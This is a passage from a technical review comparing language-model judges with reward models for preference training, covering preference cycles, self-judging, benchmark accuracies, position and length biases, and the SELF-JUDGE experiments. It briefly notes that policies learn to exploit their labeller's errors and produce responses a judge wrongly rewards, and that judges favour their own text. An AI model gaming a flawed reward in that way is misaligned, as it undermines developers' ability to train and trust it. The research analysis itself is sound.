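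Suppose each of these preferences has a probability of 2/3. Under Bradley–Terry, each winner's score must then exceed the loser's by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to 2.08, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Replacing the reward model with a judge doesn't solve this problem if the training method is DPO. The DPO loss treats β log(π/π₀) as a score, which forces the judge's verdicts back onto a single scale. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), when preferences conflict, Bradley–Terry fitting with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores ranks each response by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

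In a cycle, that average depends on how often the policy writes each alternative. If the policy writes B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, A's average is 57% and C's is 43%, because A beats the most common response. Once A becomes common, C has the higher average. Online training could therefore keep cycling among the three responses. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the pairwise structure and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For this cycle, that policy would write each response a third of the time.

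A judge's cycles may reflect noise or bias rather than values worth preserving. If a judge has a consistent ranking of three responses, but each of its verdicts independently matches that ranking with probability p, it will produce a cycle with probability p(1 − p). This is 9% for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 25% for one that guesses. On-policy responses are often close in quality, so noise alone should commonly produce cycles. A cycle that survives repeated judging in both orders is better evidence of a stable preference, though it could still come from a stable bias.

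The stronger argument for comparing responses is Tang and colleagues' point that a preference model can read both at once, which lets it use more information than a model that scores each one alone. If two responses give different years for the same bridge, a judge that sees both can identify the date as a fact to check.

### What can a model learn from judging itself?

When a model judges its own responses, the labels come from the same weights as the responses. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the information theory result that processing data can't add information to it. Self-training therefore can't give a model new evidence about the world or about what people want, but it can make the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

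Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. A sharpened model puts more probability on responses that already score highly on some internal measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum 40% of the time and each wrong answer at most 10% of the time. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise its accuracy on that sum to nearly 100% without adding any information. If its most common answer were wrong, the same training would lower its accuracy to nearly zero.

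Sharpening helps only if the model is better at recognising good responses than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of the responses after filtering or reweighting them by the model's own judgements, minus the average quality before. If 50% of a model's answers are right, and 60% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition with majority voting as the filter, and finds a positive gap on three test datasets.

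The gap varies widely between tasks. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model succeeded in 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Knowing what users want may be partly like knowing facts. A self-judge can notice that a response ignores half of the question, but it can't discover a preference that was never evident in its training data. A reward model fitted to new human comparisons adds evidence about such preferences.

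Song and colleagues also paired different models and found that the gap was larger with stronger verifiers and smaller with stronger generators. This result favours using a separate, stronger judge where one is available. When a model repeatedly trained on its own judgements, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer guarantees for repeated self-training, but their reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response, with no written verdict involved. They define failure as giving the most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs each, the failure rate is at most of the order of

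(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here κ₀ is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many responses, c is the lowest probability the model ever gives to its top response, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two responses. The κ₀ term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a large κ₀ does little lasting harm.

But success here only means that the model has become confident, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time meets the definition. The bound is also very weak for long responses. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of at most 0.9, then c is below one in a billion, and even with γδ as high as 1, n must exceed a billion before the bound drops below 100%.

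A model's likelihoods can also be a poor guide to quality. Tang and colleagues tested whether their policies could pick the better of two of their own responses by choosing the one that had become more likely relative to the starting model. The policies did no better than chance at any point in training. A self-judge uses the same weights for a different computation, reading both responses and outputting a verdict, so neither this result nor the guarantees of Fu and colleagues apply to it directly.

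## How accurately judges and reward models label fixed response pairs

Whether judges or reward models make fewer mistakes is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers give both the same response pairs, each with a known preferred response, and count how often the judge and the reward model pick that response. The share of correct picks is called static accuracy because the pairs stay the same as the policy changes. Random guessing scores 50%.

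There are many leaderboards, but fewer fair comparisons between judges and reward models. In a fair comparison, both start from the same base model and train on the same pairs. It also matters whether the test pairs resemble the training pairs, because a policy's responses become less like the training pairs as the policy trains. A prompted judge, which has not been trained for the task, is a poor substitute for a trained one in these comparisons.

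### Same base model, same training pairs

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first direct comparisons of reward models and language model judges. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, a verdict-only judge and a reasoning judge, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. For the reasoning judge, they had the model write several rationales for each pair, then used DPO to train it to prefer those that led to the right verdict.

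On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the untrained Llama model was right 52% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 68% when it reasoned first. Reasoning hardly helped after training, when the reward model and both judges scored between 73% and 74%.

The models differed more on RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. The trained reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the trained verdict-only judge 78.9%, and the reward model lower than both. But the reasoning judge's score came from a majority vote over 32 samples, which added 3.8 points. With a single sample, it would have scored about 78%, no better than the verdict-only judge.

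In a second experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on pairs about mathematics, code and logic, and the results are the clearest evidence for reasoning. On pairs similar to the training data, the reward model beat the reasoning judge by about four points. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reward model did worse than chance, while the verdict-only judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge scored 87.2%. Voting explains only about five points of the reasoning judge's lead. The reward model had presumably learned to favor some feature that usually marked the better response in its training pairs but the worse one in RewardBench's.

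This advantage depended on where the rationales came from. When a model that already had the right answer wrote them, the resulting judge did just as well on familiar pairs but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge and a reward model from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 120,000 human-labelled pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. The judge wrote eight judgments of each pair, plus one after a correct hint about the better response and one after a false hint, so that there were correct and incorrect judgments to contrast even when the first eight agreed. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the correct judgments, with a small extra loss for imitating them. Without the DPO loss, its accuracy on creative writing was 54.6%, barely above the untrained model's 53.6%.

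With it, the judge beat the reward model by three points on creative writing and by less than one on mathematics and code, and only the first difference was statistically significant. The abstract of the 2024 version calls the two kinds of model "comparable", but the abstract of the published version, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), says the judge "outperforms" the reward model. "Comparable" fits the 2024 figures better.

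Ye and colleagues also trained a reward model that reads both responses at once. It did no better than the ordinary one, scoring 69.2% against 69.4% on creative writing. In the UltraFeedback experiment, PairRM, which also reads both responses, only matched the Bradley–Terry model. Reading both responses should help in theory, but it did not improve accuracy on test pairs that resembled the training pairs.

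A third comparison uses two 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, a reward model and a judge that writes a critique first. Both were trained on 237,000 preference pairs, but the judge was also fine-tuned on 1.27 million judging examples. The reward model scored higher on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), according to figures compiled in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), while the judge scored higher on RewardBench, according to *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Part of PPE, a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), consists of human votes between chatbots' responses. The rest pairs a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, on questions where a program can check the answer.

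The table gives accuracies in per cent. The prompted judges are the untrained base models, reasoning first.

| Study and base model | Training pairs | Test pairs | Prompted judge | Trained judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | General instructions | Similar | 67.8 | 73.9 | 73–74 |
| Same | Mathematics, code, logic | Similar | 68.8 | 90.2 | About 94 |
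| Same | Mathematics, code, logic | RewardBench, reasoning only | 76.6 | 87.2 | Below 50 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | Creative writing | Similar | 53.6 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Same | Mathematics | Similar | 63.4 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Same | Code | Similar | 61.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek, 27B models | 237,000 mixed pairs | PPE | – | 62.2 | 67.5 |
| Same | Same | RewardBench | – | 86.0 | 81.7 |

On familiar pairs, a trained judge and a reward model of the same size are about equally accurate, and both are much more accurate than a prompted judge of that size. Results on unfamiliar pairs are mixed.

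### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges without human preference labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a model produced the worse response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong answer. The correct verdict was therefore known in advance, so they could train the judges with GRPO and reward each correct choice. The judges learned to write roughly 500 tokens of reasoning per comparison.

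Training raised the PPE score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 65.8% to 69.6%. Almost all of the gain was on questions with checkable answers, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy at predicting human votes rose from 65.9% to 66.3%. This kind of training seems to have made the 70B judge better at finding errors but hardly any better at predicting what people like.

The paper reports that its 70B judge beat all earlier models on PPE. The closest reward model, DeepSeek's, is less than half the size and predicted human votes better, at 68.3%. Among 8B models, J1 scored 59.8%, slightly below the reward model ArmoRM at 60.9%, but J1 was trained on 22,000 pairs and ArmoRM on a million.

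Judges and reward models sometimes can't be built on the same base model. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a 2025 dataset paper, compares reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with judges built on a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model, because attempts to train a judge from the 70B model failed.

A prompted judge's accuracy also depends on its template. Frick and colleagues tested their judges with templates from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. On the pairs with checkable answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 68% of the time with the Arena-Hard template and 59% with the AlpacaEval one. On mathematics alone, the figures were 86% and 63%. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between judges and reward models in the table above. The template mattered much less on human votes, where a group of prompted judges voting together reached only 68.6%, the best single judge 67.7% and the best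 reward model 66.6%. People disagree with each other about such pairs, so accuracy may not be able to go much above 70%.

### Standings on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, which had become too easy. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the task is to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A separate category, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

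Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the highest score in the original table, at 84.1%. A 72-billion-parameter judge from Contextual AI scored 82.1%, and the best prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%. Gemini scored 12 points higher than the Skywork model on mathematics but 18 points lower on identifying off-topic responses.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. Their best model scored 72.8% with Llama 3.1 8B as its base and 76.1% with the 70B version. The Skywork model beat both with an 8B base from the same family. Its data and training recipe therefore added about 11 points over their best 8B model, which is more than the gap between the leading judges and the leading reward models.

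*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* reports the newest results for trained judges. Its best judge, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 77.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, used as prompted judges, scored 81.5% and 74.3%. These averages exclude Ties. The Skywork reward model averages 84.7% when Ties is also excluded from the original table, but the comparison is rough because the two papers may have presented the four responses to judges differently. Both prompted judges date from 2025, and a current frontier model might well do better.

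Judges seem to do better than reward models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a labeller notices subtle errors despite differences in style. In the results that Song and colleagues collected for *IRPM*, a 32-billion-parameter J1 judge scored 90.3% and two reward models scored between 67% and 68%, though the reward models were from 2024. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8% on RewardBench but only 55.7% on PPE. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, let alone on a new policy's responses.

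Test examples can also leak into the training data. When Hong, Yu and colleagues prepared HelpSteer3-Preference for the 2026 self-distillation paper, they found that about 918 of its 1,553 validation examples also appeared word for word in the training set. A model trained on that set could get many pairs in the uncleaned validation set right from memory.

### Position, length and a model's own text

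Two models with the same overall accuracy can have very different biases. Position bias affects only pairwise judges, since a reward model scores each response separately. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues found that an untrained Llama 8B judge was right 67.4% of the time with the responses in one order and 42.3% with them swapped.

They tried several remedies for position bias. One was to train the judge on both orders of every pair, and another was to reward it only if it was right in both. They also trained a pointwise judge, which avoids the bias but can produce ties. The table shows their results on the checkable part of PPE.

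| Judge | Verdict changes with order, or scores tie (%) | Right in both orders, or right by score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 44.1 | 30.2 |
| 8B, trained on one order per pair | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| 8B, trained on both orders | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| 8B, rewarded only if right in both | 28.7 | 43.9 |
| 8B, pointwise | 9.4 | 53.8 |
| 70B, trained on both orders | 21.9 | 61.2 |
| 70B, pointwise | 13.7 | 65.0 |

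Seeing both orders in training did nothing for the 8B judge's consistency here, though it helped on JudgeBench. The stricter reward helped on both.

The pointwise judges score far higher in the last column, which counts every changed verdict as a failure. If a developer discards the pairs with changed verdicts, the pairwise judges are slightly more accurate on the rest, but they leave fewer pairs to use. The pairwise 8B judge with the stricter reward leaves 71% of pairs and labels about 62% of those correctly, while the pointwise 8B judge leaves 91% and labels about 59% correctly. At 70B, accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 78% for the pairwise judge and 75% for the pointwise one.

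In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to train away several biases at once. They changed the order, length or format of the responses in a judging task without changing their meaning, then used DPO to favour verdicts that were unaffected by the changes. Leaving out this stage lowered the finished judge's agreement with human labels by 1.1 points, and with the labels in two other test sets by 1.2 and 3.4 points. These effects are modest, and they measure agreement rather than the biases themselves. The full training also raised the share of cases in which the judge's scores were consistent with its pairwise verdicts from 60.6% to 65.5%, which left about a third inconsistent.

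Length bias affects both kinds of labeller. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that rewards length, which scored 31% on programming questions because the longer response was usually wrong. Two reward models also scored below 50% on those questions, while the prompted judges scored between 52% and 58%. An 8B reward model trained on data designed to counteract such biases scored highest, at 74%. This suggests that the training data matters more than the kind of labeller.

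Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by adding biases to their mathematics data. In some training pairs, GPT-4o lengthened the correct solution by adding a rephrased copy of it, or rewrote the two solutions in different styles. The test pairs had the opposite bias, so a model that had learned to rely on length or style would fail. The judge was less affected than the reward model. A version trained without rationales did significantly worse than the full judge once more than a fifth of the training pairs had the style bias, or a third had the length bias. Rationales made no difference on unmodified test pairs, so they seem to help by keeping a judge from learning biases in its training data.

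Rationales don't always show how the judge decided. As training made the judge's verdicts more accurate, GPT-4o rated them as less consistent with the rationales. In one case the judge picked the right solution to an arithmetic problem, but its rationale discussed presentation and didn't mention the other solution's calculation error.

Language model judges can also recognise and favour their own text, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024. Yang and colleagues list this among the biases they trained against but give no separate figure for it. This bias distorts comparisons between models, including the benchmarks researchers use to grade policies. In on-policy training with a self-judge, both responses come from the judge's own model, so a uniform preference for its own text cancels out. The judge could still prefer whichever response is more typical of the model, which would reinforce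 the model's existing habits.

### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models with real users. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model chose the preferred response, and the rejected one was drawn at random from its ranking. They trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

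The best policy scored 1216 and the starting model 1178, so people would prefer the best policy's responses about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, including one trained on labels from a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these results better than the other measures, with a correlation of about 0.77. That figure is uncertain because there were only nine policies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and because Frick and colleagues singled out this measure after comparing many. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had chosen only reward models that did well on it, so the scores varied little. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. This fits the idea that a policy learns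 to exploit its labeller's errors.

In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could perform quite differently, and how well accuracy predicted performance depended on how the researchers measured accuracy.

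Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed model on seven tests, and the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly, and these had started from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

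The link is weak partly because benchmark pairs differ from training pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model in RLHF scores only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. Many benchmark pairs also contain deliberate errors. In RewardBench 2, for example, some of the bad responses answer a slightly altered question.

A best-of-N test is closer to real training because the labeller must choose among one model's responses to the same prompt, many of which are close in quality. As in training, some of the labeller's mistakes matter more than others. Confusing two poor responses does no harm if neither would win, but training would reinforce a flawed response that keeps winning.

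The 2026 self-distillation paper includes such a test of three judges built on the same 30B Qwen3 model. The first was trained by reinforcement learning on its verdicts alone. The second was trained to imitate what it would have written if it had seen a human annotator's reasons for the label. The third was trained the same way as the second, but on only 30% of the tokens, leaving out those where seeing the reasons had made the model most certain of its wording. GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt, and each judge chose a winner by knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each winner with a reference response. All figures are in per cent.

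| Judge's training | RewardBench 2, without Ties | RM-Bench, chat only | Win rate of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 74.8 | 74.1 | 55.6 |
| Imitation, all tokens | 74.8 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| Imitation, selected tokens | 77.2 | 80.5 | 63.2 |

The first two judges had the same average score on RewardBench 2, but their selections differed by 5.6 points. The first judge was better at mathematics, and the second was better at factual accuracy and staying on topic, which are probably more useful for judging stories. Ranking all three judges by their accuracy on chat gave the right order, so a benchmark close to the intended use may be more useful than a broad one, though three judges are too few to establish that.

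Even this test leaves out the hardest part of training, when the model can learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly rewards. GLM-4.5-Air wrote all eight responses without being trained on the judge's feedback.

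## Training one model as both policy and judge: the SELF-JUDGE experiments

Finding out how a labeller's mistakes affect a policy requires training the policy. Lee and colleagues did so in early 2024 with SELF-JUDGE, a method in which one model writes the responses and a frozen copy of it picks the better one. The resulting policies scored 9 to 11 points higher on AlpacaEval than policies trained by RLHF with a separate reward model. Most of this lead seems to come from training on fresh responses with the DPO loss. No run used a reward model to label fresh responses for DPO training, so the experiments don't establish that judges are better labellers than reward models.

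Lee and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in August 2024. Their base model, Llama-2-7B, is very weak by 2026 standards, so the absolute scores are only of historical interest. The comparisons are still useful because the study varied the labeller, the training algorithm and the age of the responses while keeping the base model the same.

### One dataset, two tasks

SELF-JUDGE starts with what Lee and colleagues call judge-augmented supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on preference data trains a model to imitate the preferred responses and discards the rejected ones. The augmented version also uses each pair to train the model to judge responses.

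Take the question about the railway bridge, and suppose the annotator preferred the response that admits ignorance to the one that invents an engineer. This pair gives the model three training examples:

1. The question, with the honest response as the text to imitate.
2. A judging template with the honest response as A and the invented one as B, and the answer "A".
3. The same template with the responses swapped, and the answer "B".

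All three use the usual next-token loss, so judging is one more kind of instruction for the model to follow. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning is the most common way to train language model judges, but in SELF-JUDGE the same model also learns to write responses.

The online DPO loop then uses two copies of the finished model. One is trained as the policy, and the other stays frozen and serves as both reference model and judge.

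Lee and colleagues ran the method on two datasets. HH-Helpful supplied 43,835 pairs of an assistant's replies, along with human choices between them that Anthropic collected. The imitation data also included preferred responses from a later and better version of that assistant. UltraFeedback supplied 57,266 pairs labeled by GPT-4, which rated responses from four language models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following.

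The loop made three passes over the prompts, which on HH-Helpful meant about 131,500 newly sampled pairs and roughly 2,050 updates. Lee and colleagues used LoRA in this stage to save computation. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### The judge was slightly more accurate

The reward model also started from Llama-2-7B. The table gives each labeller's accuracy on held-out pairs, in per cent.

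| Labeller | HH-Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 66.1 | 79.9 |
| Judge, trained only to judge | 66.5 | – |
| Judge, also trained to imitate preferred responses | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| Same, with the later assistant's responses added | 67.8 | – |
| Judge with principles | – | 81.6 |
| Judge with principles and rationales | – | 84.0 |

A judge trained only on judging was no better than the reward model. Adding imitation training improved the judge by nearly two points on HH-Helpful, so its small advantage there came from the extra training data rather than the judging format. Reward models can also be trained with an imitation loss, as Anthropic researchers had suggested in 2021, but the one in this comparison wasn't.

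On UltraFeedback, the judge without principles beat the reward model by 0.6 points. The test set was a tenth of about 64,000 prompts, so chance could produce a gap of that size. The best judge's four-point lead is too large to be chance, but that judge was trained on much more information. Splitting the ratings by principle increased its training examples from 57,266 to 202,887, and its training data also included GPT-4's written reasons, while the reward model was trained only on the overall preferences.

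Because its rationales come after the verdict, this judge still needs only one token to label a pair.

Learning to judge slightly lowered the quality of the model's responses at first. On HH-Helpful, the jointly trained model that entered the loop won 20.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 24.8% for a model fine-tuned only on responses. On UltraFeedback, the jointly trained model won 67.4% and the response-only model 69.0%. Adding principles without rationales lowered the jointly trained model's UltraFeedback win rate to 59.3%, and adding rationales raised it to 65.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the version with only principles had too many one-letter answers in its training mix, and that the longer rationales made those examples more like normal text.

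### The policies

Lee and colleagues compared SELF-JUDGE with offline DPO, RLHF using PPO, and three methods that use batches of sampled responses. In RSO, a judge selects and labels responses from the starting model before DPO training begins. ReST and RAFT score the policy's own responses with a reward model and fine-tune the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones.

GPT-4 graded all the responses, and win rates are in per cent. The opponent on AlpacaEval was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On VicunaEval, which has 80 questions, the opponent was the model fine-tuned only on responses from the same dataset.

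| Method | HH-Helpful: AlpacaEval | HH-Helpful: VicunaEval | HH-Helpful: MT-Bench | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.8 | 50.0 | 4.63 | 69.0 | 5.08 |
| Offline DPO | 35.1 | 60.6 | 4.73 | 80.3 | 5.74 |
| RSO | 34.3 | 64.4 | 4.42 | 77.7 | 5.69 |
| ReST | 27.4 | 55.0 | 4.53 | 73.0 | 5.47 |
| RAFT | 32.5 | 59.4 | 4.43 | 71.1 | 5.32 |
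| RLHF | 33.5 | 53.8 | 4.29 | 71.7 | 5.40 |
| SELF-JUDGE | 44.9 | 76.3 | 4.80 | 80.8 | 6.00 |

AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a gap of less than about five points between two models could come from the choice of questions. SELF-JUDGE's leads on HH-Helpful were well above that, at 11 points over RLHF and 10 over offline DPO. On UltraFeedback, it beat RLHF by 9 points but offline DPO by only half a point, or four questions. It also led offline DPO by 0.26 on MT-Bench, which is a much smaller benchmark.

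One likely reason is that the fixed UltraFeedback pairs were very good training data for this model. Their labels also came from GPT-4, which later graded the policies. Offline DPO learned from those labels directly, while SELF-JUDGE learned from a judge that reproduced them about 80% of the time. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of fresh responses may have roughly cancelled the harm from worse labels.

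Adding principles and rationales made the judge 3.5 points more accurate on held-out pairs but didn't clearly improve the policy. SELF-JUDGE scored 80.0% on AlpacaEval and 6.12 on MT-Bench with them, compared with 80.8% and 6.00 without them. The policy trained with them started about two points lower on AlpacaEval, so it gained slightly more during training, but the difference is within the noise.

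### Was it the judge?

The SELF-JUDGE run on HH-Helpful differs from the RLHF run in its labeller, its training algorithm and its starting model. Another experiment makes it possible to separate some of this. Lee and colleagues also ran RLHF with judges supplying the reward, including the judge from the SELF-JUDGE run. These are the AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent:

| Labeller | RLHF with PPO | Online DPO |
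|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 33.5 | Not run |
| SELF-JUDGE's judge | 28.5 | 44.9 |

With PPO, the reward model did better than the judge. Two other versions of the judge reached 29.6% and 26.2%, so none of the three matched the reward model, though the best of them came close enough for the difference to be noise. With the same judge, switching from PPO to online DPO was worth 16 points, which is more than SELF-JUDGE's whole lead over RLHF. (The starting models also differed, but SELF-JUDGE's was the weaker of the two.)

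The SELF-JUDGE experiments do not include online DPO with pairs labelled by a reward model, so they cannot settle whether the judge produces a better policy than a reward model would. If the reward model's labels had also produced a policy at about 45%, the judge's only advantage would have been removing the need for a separate model. Other researchers have since run that comparison with different models.

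The PPO runs, however, put the judge at a disadvantage. PPO needs a single score for each response, so Lee and colleagues had the judge compare each new response with the preferred response from the dataset and used the probability that the new one was better as the reward. Responses that clearly beat the dataset's response get similar rewards, because their probabilities are all close to 1. If a decent response wins with probability 0.97 and an excellent one with probability 0.99, their rewards differ by only 0.02, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model would score them 1.1 apart, the gap in log-odds. The KL penalty easily outweighs a difference as small as 0.02. This probably happened often, because the preferred responses in HH-Helpful were not hard to beat.

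An earlier method compared each response with a blank one instead. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the reward was always close to 1, presumably because almost anything is better than no answer. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024), a closely related method published a few months later, also compares responses with a blank one, but only to rank them before pairing them up. The model then compares the two responses in each pair directly to estimate how strongly it prefers one. Comparing with a blank response is safer for ranking than as a reward for PPO, because a ranking can be correct even when the scores differ only slightly.

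The RLHF baseline also looks weak. It scored 4.29 on MT-Bench, below the 4.63 of the fine-tuned model it started from, and barely beat that model on VicunaEval. Lee and colleagues didn't search for good hyperparameters for any method. This treated the methods equally, but PPO has more hyperparameters to set than DPO does, so a carefully tuned RLHF run might have narrowed the gap.

### The effect of fresh responses

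The evidence for on-policy training is stronger. Lee and colleagues used DPO to train the SELF-JUDGE starting model on HH-Helpful in three ways: with the dataset's own pairs, with responses sampled in advance and labelled by the judge, and with fresh responses labelled by the same judge.

| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | VicunaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 20.3 | – | 4.19 |
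| Offline: pairs from the dataset | 28.6 | 58.8 | 4.68 |
| Off-policy: responses sampled in advance | 32.0 | 64.4 | 4.59 |
| On-policy: fresh responses | 44.9 | 76.3 | 4.80 |

The policy reached 32.0% when the judge labelled responses sampled in advance, and 44.9% when the same judge labelled fresh responses. The judge's accuracy can't explain that 13-point difference. Lanchantin and colleagues later also found a large benefit from fresh responses, using a reward model as the labeller.

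The runs also differed in ways other than freshness. The fixed datasets repeated the same pairs on each of the three passes, while the on-policy run sampled new ones each time and so trained on about three times as many distinct pairs. The off-policy method also filters its responses before pairing them, which the on-policy run didn't do.

The judge's small lead in accuracy over the reward model probably explains very little. If both made independent errors, the reward model, at 66.1% accuracy, would need about 23% more pairs than the judge, at 67.8%, to give an equally clear signal. A developer could get those pairs by running the loop a little longer. The study does not show whose systematic errors were more harmful.

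### Variations on the method

Since the policy starts out as a judge, it could keep judging while it trains, without a separate frozen copy. Lee and colleagues tried this on HH-Helpful and scored 42.4% on AlpacaEval and 4.67 on MT-Bench, compared with 44.9% and 4.80 using the frozen judge. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. A judge that keeps training could in theory improve along with the policy, but there was little reason to expect that here because it got no further judging examples once the loop began.

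Lee and colleagues also repeated the loop on UltraFeedback, using the trained policy from each round as both policy and judge for the next. The AlpacaEval win rate rose over three rounds, by less each time. They conclude that the model kept its ability to judge, because having it choose among 16 of its own responses still raised the win rate after every round. This test is indirect, because a judge that had become biased toward longer answers, or toward another feature that GPT-4 also rates highly when judging AlpacaEval, could still pass it.

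A larger model gained more from learning both tasks together. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on HH-Helpful rose from 66.9% without the imitation data to 72.1% with it, while the 7B model gained less than two points. If that trend continued, scaling up the policy would by itself improve the judge. However, the trend rests on only two model sizes, and the study includes no 13B policy trained through the loop.

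### Choosing among sixteen responses

A model that can judge can also choose among its own responses at inference time. Lee and colleagues had each trained policy write 16 responses to a question and then pick one by knockout tournament. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 80.8% to 84.5% for the plain UltraFeedback model, and from 80.0% to 88.4% for the model trained with principles and rationales.

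This is the clearest benefit of the better judge in the study. The two policies were about equally good at writing a single response, so the difference comes mainly from how well they chose. The better judge also picked shorter, less repetitive responses, although GPT-4 tends to favour long ones when grading. When one user asked for the names of the parties to a recording contract, the plain judge chose a response that lists them twice and then describes the contract's other terms. The better judge chose one that lists them once and adds one sentence.

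The tournament requires writing 16 responses instead of one, then making 15 comparisons. Judging each comparison in both orders under each of the four principles would take 120 short judgements per question. A reward model would need only 16 scores, but the study doesn't report how well one would choose among the responses. The 88.4% also isn't comparable with the 71.7% for RLHF, because the RLHF policy wrote only one response.

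### How far to trust the scores

No people rated the finished policies. People labeled the training data for HH-Helpful, but for UltraFeedback GPT-4 both labeled the training data and graded the policies.

Response length may also have affected the results. Where two UltraFeedback responses had the same average rating, Lee and colleagues counted the longer one as better, so every method trained on that dataset learned to favour longer responses slightly. The version of AlpacaEval they used doesn't correct for length. They give average lengths for the UltraFeedback policies but not for the HH-Helpful ones, where SELF-JUDGE had its largest lead.

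One example from HH-Helpful asks for the name of the actor Chris Tucker's first film. The offline DPO policy answers *Friday* in about 30 words. The SELF-JUDGE policy gives the same answer in about 120 words and adds several mistakes, such as calling *Rush Hour*, an action comedy, a drama. Lee and colleagues present the longer response as richer in information. A grader that doesn't check the details might well rate it higher, and so might a 7B judge during training.

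The SELF-JUDGE paper acknowledges two limits. The method still needs an initial preference dataset labeled by people or a strong model. It also wasn't tested for safety. The paper excludes the half of Anthropic's dataset that deals with harmful requests, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and warns against using the method without a separate safety review.

### Later attempts to combine the two roles

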